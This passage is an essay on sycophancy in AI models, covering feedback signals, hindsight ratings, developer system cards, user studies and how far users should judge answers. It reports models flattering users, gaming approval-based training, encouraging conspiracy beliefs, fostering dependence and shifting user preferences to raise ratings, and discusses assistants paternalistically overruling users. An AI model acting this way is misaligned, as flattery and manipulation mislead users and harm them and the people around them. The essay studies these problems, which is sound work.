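Checking the responses that get a thumbs-down is essential. If 20% of users give a thumbs-down to a correction and 5% give one to flattery, penalizing every thumbs-down teaches the model to flatter, just as rewarding every thumbs-up would. Using the clicks only to choose which responses to review avoids this problem.

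OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that the company tests new models on a set of anonymised conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its later tests also record whether a model repeats the specific error that a user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to repeat these errors.

A test set made up of conversations in which an older model failed can make a new model look better than it is, because the older model might also get some of them right on a second attempt. The developer should run the older model on the set again, and preferably test both models on conversations flagged from a third model.

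The larger limitation is that users flag only the faults they notice. They may report an invented quotation or a broken link, but someone who believes a flattering answer has nothing to report. Searching for thumbs-down ratings would never have led OpenAI to the café owner. To find her, reviewers would also have had to read a random sample of the answers people liked.

### Asking again after the outcome

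Users might notice more faults if the developer asked them to rate answers later. Someone who rates an answer straight away is partly rating a prediction of how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. For example, an assistant that tells a user their café will be profitable gets credit for this before the user knows whether it's true.

*RLHS*, a paper by Princeton researchers, proposes a remedy called hindsight feedback, in which the user decides what to do, learns what happened and only then gives a rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people come to harm for the sake of a rating would be unethical, so the researchers had a language model simulate the user's decision and its consequences. The predicted consequences may be wrong, but they don't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve its rating by making a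 bad product sound good.

The researchers trained shopping assistants on either immediate or hindsight ratings, all from a language model playing the customer. They then recruited 200 people to use the assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

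| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what an ordinary A/B test would have recorded. With about 100 people in each group, a difference of 0.05 is well within what chance could produce, so the test would have found no clear difference between the two assistants.

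The researchers scored each outcome by its true value: −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged below zero, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. A developer could not have identified its badly served customers from their first ratings, because those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the customers had done.

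This is strong evidence that a short delay can change a verdict, but the task suits the method unusually well because whether a product has 8K resolution is a factual question, and the answer was in a table. A language model simulating the consequences of leaving a partner would have to invent them, and it might invent whatever its training had made seem likely. The effect on sycophancy in general was also small. On a separate benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667.

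Real outcomes don't show users what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but a simulation could. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. Similarly, a café owner who drops her plan on the assistant's advice never sees the losses she avoided. If the developer asks her six months later, she may remember only that the assistant discouraged her. A simulation could show her that she would have lost $300 on her first 1,000 cups.

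### Long-term satisfaction and return visits

After the April update, OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If that means asking people weeks later whether the advice helped them, it extends hindsight feedback. Collecting these answers would be slow, and people who had stopped using the product would be the hardest to reach.

Return visits are much easier to collect, because the log records them for every user. But people also come back for reasons other than satisfaction. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 users of a frank assistant return after a month because they have new tasks for it. A more flattering version loses 30 of them but gains 60 who now find it hard to make a decision without its reassurance. Retention rises from 40% to 43%, which the developer sees as a 7.5% improvement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to use the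 sycophantic models again, so developers have reason to expect retention to rise with sycophancy.

Even a perfect measure of long-term satisfaction would be difficult to train on. If someone gets 200 responses from an assistant in a month and then returns, the log contains one positive result and doesn't show which responses led the person to return. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts, although retention and trust are among the signals they would like to explore.

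A developer that tracks return visits needs a separate measure of dependence, such as whether the assistant encourages people to rely on it instead of friends or professionals. The developer could also ask returning users whether they would choose to use the assistant less. Anthropic plans to interview people after they receive guidance from Claude, because transcripts don't show what people do next. In its study, 22% of people mentioned also having sought support elsewhere, and others may have done so without mentioning it.

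### What developers have reported since 2025

The published figures for ChatGPT and Claude come from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, which chose the conversations and relied mainly on automated graders. Two of the more recent reports are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, and Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Source | What the developer measured | Result |
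|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophancy score on stored conversations (lower is better) | GPT-4o 0.145; GPT-5's main model 0.052; its reasoning model 0.040 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophantic responses in early A/B tests, GPT-5's main model against GPT-4o | Down 69% for free users and 75% for paid users |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Conversations asking for personal guidance that contained sycophancy | 9% overall; 25% on relationships; 38% on spirituality |
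| OpenAI, August 2026 | Acceptable replies in simulated chats that test emotional reliance | 98.9% for the previous default model; 96.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Tests of user wellbeing, child safety, bias and other safeguards | Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 |

The GPT-5 results point to a large improvement, and the agreement between stored conversations and live traffic makes them more credible. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so a good result on a similar score is unsurprising. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't explain how the score works or how often human judges agree with it. The live result is also a relative change, so it doesn't show how common sycophancy still is. A 69% fall could be from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

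ChatGPT also had a router that sent each message to one of several GPT-5 models. OpenAI continually trained the router on signals that included which responses users preferred. User approval could therefore change which model answered a message, even after OpenAI had tested each model.

Anthropic's study is more informative about where sycophancy occurs. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user and selected those that asked for personal guidance. Of these, 12% were about relationships, and 25% of the relationship conversations were sycophantic. Anthropic worked on relationships first because they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations, even though the rate for spirituality was higher.

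The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used criteria such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades, using conversations that users had agreed to share. The criteria are harder to apply to spirituality than to a business plan. If someone asks what a tarot card means for their new job, one judge might consider an answer within the terms of tarot sycophantic, while another might consider it ordinary courtesy. The 38% is worth investigating, but it depends heavily on how the grader distinguished between the two. Anthropic's 9% is also not comparable with OpenAI's 0.052, because the companies used different definitions, graders and conversations.

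Newer system cards make sycophancy hard to track over time. The August 2026 card lists no section on sycophancy in its contents. The nearest test uses simulated users who try to draw the model into unhealthy reliance. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's result as comparable to its predecessor's, although the share of unacceptable replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so such replies should be far rarer in normal use. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released the following month, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test.

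Anthropic's summaries are even broader. The company says that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about its usage policy, wellbeing, bias and integrity. Sycophancy could rise without changing this combined judgment if something else improved.

The August card also records a release decision much like the one in the worked example. In simulated chats about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments, released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, but the live test may also have been too small to detect the problem. If the old model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, it should give about five in a test with 50,000 conversations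 per model, and even a doubling to ten with the new model would be hard to distinguish from chance.

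## Are users the right judges of their own conversations?

A developer who puts correction ahead of approval when deciding what to release will sometimes overrule the people who use the assistant. If most café owners prefer to hear that their plan is bold, a developer who withholds the praise claims to know better than they do what a good answer is. The developer needs to justify that claim, because users are well placed to judge their own conversations.

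### The case for users

Users know what they are trying to do. Suppose the café owner has a good pension and mainly wants company. Losing $300 on every 1,000 cups might then be worth it to her for a room full of regulars, and "bold" might be a reasonable word for her plan. An annotator who marked the praise as a mistake would be assuming that her main goal is profit. The owner also bears the loss if the advice is bad.

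Annotators may not share users' values either, which is one reason Han and colleagues gave for training on hearts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, such as an antisemitic trope, training on their majority view will almost certainly produce a harmful assistant. Users insulted by the assistant could have pointed out the problem.

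Rejecting users' judgments also invites the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to risky conversations, but they don't conclude that developers should train an assistant to hold good values and apply them to everyone. They think each person has to discover their own values, and that an assistant can disempower users by substituting its judgment for theirs, even if the aim is to help them. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrong that person by pressing them to prioritize either economic needs or the forest.

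The users who protested the loss of GPT-4o made a practical version of this case. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a creative partner or a companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users protested again in early 2026, when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

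That figure suggests that few people still used the model, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. It also understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for months and had tried its replacement, so their verdict was more considered and drew on more experience than a thumbs-up given ten seconds after an answer appears.

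### What users say about sycophancy

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments that some 54,000 people wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They read the discussions for themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

Many of these users had noticed the flattery and set out to test it. One gave ChatGPT weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Some resented what they found, including a user with health anxiety who complained that ChatGPT gave out statistics about illness without question, which made the anxiety worse. Around 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, such as telling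 ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Other users skipped the compliments, switched to another assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

Others valued the same behaviour, particularly people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. A user who claimed to work in mental health defended GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support took courage. This probably isn't sycophancy, since the statement may well be true and someone in distress may need to hear it. Another user responded to a discussion of a woman going through a divorce, whose chatbot had reportedly only flattered her and never challenged her. The user argued that outsiders didn't know her inner experience and that the validation had clearly helped her. This is a defence of sycophancy itself, and it relies entirely on the woman's authority to say what helped.

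Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. This near tie is weak evidence of how users overall are split, because word lists handle sarcasm badly, the search terms came from academic papers on sycophancy, and Reddit's users are younger and more comfortable with technology than most people. The study is better evidence that users disagree, and that some want opposite things from the same product.

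Sycophancy can also be hard to notice. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's account. The user may have meant the restored version, but that version was reportedly sycophantic too.

### Errors and outcomes that users miss

Users can't penalise an error they don't notice, such as the hidden booking failure. They can also miss errors when the evidence is in plain view. In one group of about 50 Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users who had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with the assistant's encouragement. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still expressed belief in the theories rather than regret.

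Outside judges don't see everything either. An annotator reading one of those conversations would know nothing about the relatives whom the user suspected. It might be better to show users more, such as the tool's error message or the source of a claim, and let them judge. This works well for a failed booking but badly for someone who treats every coincidence as confirmation. That person will read the new information the same way, so somebody outside the conversation has to check the facts.

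Timing causes a different problem. ChatGPT's praise convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed, but the user lost all confidence in it after learning that other people thought the flattery was deliberate. The user would have rated the conversation highly at first and poorly afterwards. Developers could ask people again later, and the shopping experiment with delayed ratings showed that this can reverse a verdict, so the objection is to when developers ask rather than to whom they ask.

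But a later verdict isn't always a better one. This user gave up because the praise turned out to be worthless, not because the project had failed, and the project might have been good. Waiting also gives the assistant more time to change the person who will judge it.

### Preferences that the assistant has changed

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant that had learned to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her diet and her assistant, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

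To make the problem precise, the researchers let the reward depend on the state of mind of the person giving it. The assistant's total score is

Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the assistant does, sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows and θ is the state of mind that does the judging. The formula is incomplete until someone chooses θ. In another of their examples, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob as he is now would score this at −100 each time. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and as a believer he would score it at +100. Over ten steps, the choice of judge decides the result:

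| Whose preferences score each step | Total for showing Bob conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's at that moment | +800 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 |

The second row resembles a recommender system that counts clicks as they happen. The third resembles asking for a verdict after the conversation ends, which is how Carroll and colleagues interpret ordinary training on human choices between answers.

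Relying on a person's original preferences can trap them, even though it seems safer. If a user of a therapy chatbot starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compare eight definitions of alignment, and each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows the assistant to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant can meet this condition only by doing nothing.

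Measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't reliably help. It can reveal the harm of clickbait, which people enjoy at first and later learn to distrust. But the researchers also consider a simplified case in which a person can change only once. They prove that if the changed person would give higher ratings, on average, than the original person ever could, then maximising satisfaction over a long enough period will favour making the change. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's proposal to reward long-term satisfaction.

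The GPT-4o protesters are a hard case for the same reason. Months of use made them experienced judges of the model, but may also have shaped what they wanted from it. Their protests alone can't show which effect was larger.

The best reply is that good influence changes people too. A music teacher gives a student new tastes, and the student then judges the lessons by those tastes. Carroll and colleagues concede that the mathematics can't distinguish a teacher from a manipulator, because the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence is welcome. They also observe that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how preferences should change. Both points are fair, but most teachers don't choose their methods only by how highly pupils rate them afterwards. Training on approval selects for whatever raises ratings, so a developer needs another standard for deciding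 which changes are acceptable.

### People outside the conversation

In some of the relationship conversations Sharma and colleagues examined, Claude described users' partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Some of those partners may have deserved it, but none of them could give their side or rate Claude's responses.

Other users also have a stake, because a thumbs-up can train the model that everyone uses. Someone who wants blunt criticism may get praise instead because other people rated praise highly. One person in the Reddit study suggested that their own liking for affirmation might be the reason others were getting sycophantic replies.

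Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example with a sharper conflict. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers accurately measure what they would enjoy but don't determine whether the developer should build the model. The researchers suggest that the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

Everyone affected by an answer need not get a vote on it. Giving users' partners a say in private conversations would be intrusive, and dangerous if a partner were violent. Many users also care about the people they discuss, so their judgments already take some account of others. Rules can protect outsiders better than ratings can. An assistant can decline to diagnose someone it has never met, or try to calm an angry user who wants to hurt someone, without asking the other person to rate the reply.

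### Choices that users would not endorse

People also act against their own wishes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host takes it away.

Their model of an online platform divides each user in two. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A thoughtful self decides whether to visit, and regains control whenever the impulse lapses. Each item is worth v on average to the thoughtful self until it has had enough, and an item's worth of time is worth W elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q, and the impulse keeps the user there regardless with probability p. If the user visits at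 all, the averages are

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the time after the user has had enough. It makes the visit longer and the benefit smaller. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, for example:

| | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Content stays worthwhile for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
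| Content is harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The second and third rows look identical in a log of visit lengths, although one change helped the user and the other did harm. In the last two rows, engagement climbs until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the failure comes from mistaking what people do for what they want, not from greed. They write about feeds of posts and videos, but a person who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance could fit the same description.

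A critic can question the model's assumption that the thoughtful self's preferences should prevail, since people's considered plans can be too harsh or too ambitious. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that helped him achieve this ambition would make him miserable.

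Peter Railton, another philosopher, offers a more careful test in *Moral Realism* (1986). A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. If he fully understood his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what this informed self would want the actual Lonnie to want, which may differ from what the informed self would want for himself. This distinction matters for advice because a fully informed café owner would have no use for a lesson about the thirty cents, but would want her uninformed self to have one.

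Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. They work when someone changes their mind because they learned something, but less well when someone's values change through a new way of life or adapt to an addictive environment, because neither the earlier nor the later self is necessarily better informed.

Many users already state their considered wishes, which is a good answer to this objection. Someone who tells ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and later gives a thumbs-down to a challenge, has left two conflicting records of what they want. A developer can prioritize the instruction without claiming to know the person better than they know themselves. But most people never write such an instruction, and those most attached to praise may be the least likely to.

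### Four roles for users

A man who has taken an antidepressant for two years feels well, dislikes how emotionally flat the drug makes him, and plans to stop tomorrow without telling his doctor. He asks an AI assistant to tell him he is being brave. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and his depression may return, so doctors usually reduce the dose gradually. How the assistant should respond depends on how much authority the man has over what it says.

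| The user's role | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Final authority | Praises the plan, since he wants praise and will approve of it |
| One voice among several | Gives whichever answer scores best after the developer combines his approval with the judgments of doctors, annotators and others |
| Authority on taste and purpose, but not on fact | Explains the risk of stopping suddenly, takes his complaint about the drug seriously and helps him plan what to ask his doctor |
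| Authority only on reflection | Gives the answer he would want if he understood the risks and had time to think |

Making the user the final authority is never paternalistic, but it soon becomes unworkable because his verdict can change. He wants praise tonight, but next week, when he is dizzy and unable to sleep, he may wish the assistant had warned him. Asking him again would only produce another verdict, so the developer has to decide which one counts.

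Treating him as one voice among several comes closest to how Meta and OpenAI combine rewards. It has a theoretical basis in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. If everyone involved is rational in a certain technical sense and shares the same beliefs, and the group always prefers what all its members prefer, then the group's preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs:

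U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones, but equal weights would be strange here, because the man has to live with the drug and the doctors know what it does. A sum also combines questions that should be judged separately. If his approval has enough weight, a response can score well despite a false statement about withdrawal. The doctors' role becomes paternalistic if their views have enough weight to override his on whether feeling flat is tolerable.

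Giving him authority over taste and purpose, but not over fact, avoids both results and handles this case best. Approving of an answer that says it's safe to stop suddenly doesn't make it safe, but the doctors can't decide for him how much a flat emotional life matters. Many questions mix fact and value, though. Whether stopping is "worth it" depends on the chance of a relapse, which even his doctor can only estimate, and on how bad a relapse would be for him. He may also be both brave and mistaken. The assistant becomes paternalistic if it keeps repeating the warning after he has understood it, or treats his willingness to accept a risk as a factual error.

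Deferring to what the user would want on reflection is attractive in principle, and it explains why the warning serves him even though he didn't ask for it. But nobody can observe what he would want on reflection, so a person or a model has to predict it. A model might predict what its developer considers sensible and attribute that to him. If he says he has thought about it for months, and the assistant insists that his real self disagrees, the assistant is using reflection as an excuse to overrule him. It is safer to ask him, for example, whether he would like to hear the risks before he decides.

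Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target with the ideal of a good assistant. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the person make an informed decision, without pretending to know the best option or trying to optimise their life. It also respects the values behind the person's requests, which can matter more than the requests themselves. For the man with the antidepressant, this is close to the third role. Developers should then ask annotators whether an answer is good assistance for someone in his position, which they can judge without sharing his tastes. Someone must still define good assistance, and the researchers want everyone with a stake to negotiate that standard, which AI companies currently write themselves.

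### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec treats flattery mainly as a matter of honesty. If a user states an opinion along with a question, the assistant may sympathise with the opinion, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. The facts in its answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question. On subjective questions, such as the quality of a piece of writing, it should give constructive criticism and explain its reasoning. Users can still decide a great deal about tone and what they want help with, which is close to giving them authority over taste and purpose, but not over fact.

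The Spec deals with engagement more indirectly. It forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This applies even if a lonely user likes such language, so OpenAI is relying on its own judgment of what is good for people.

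Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and rules out white lies.

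This gives more authority to what users would endorse on reflection, and it relies more on Claude's judgment because Claude has to estimate what that is for each person. Anthropic prefers cultivating judgment to writing strict rules for most situations. To limit the resulting paternalism, the constitution tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally to err on the side of their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. For the man with the antidepressant, that would mean warning him honestly, not praising him for stopping suddenly, and then respecting his decision, even though Claude might consider it unwise.

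Neither document makes user approval the standard for a good answer or gives users control over that standard. However, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, but the company decided which ones.
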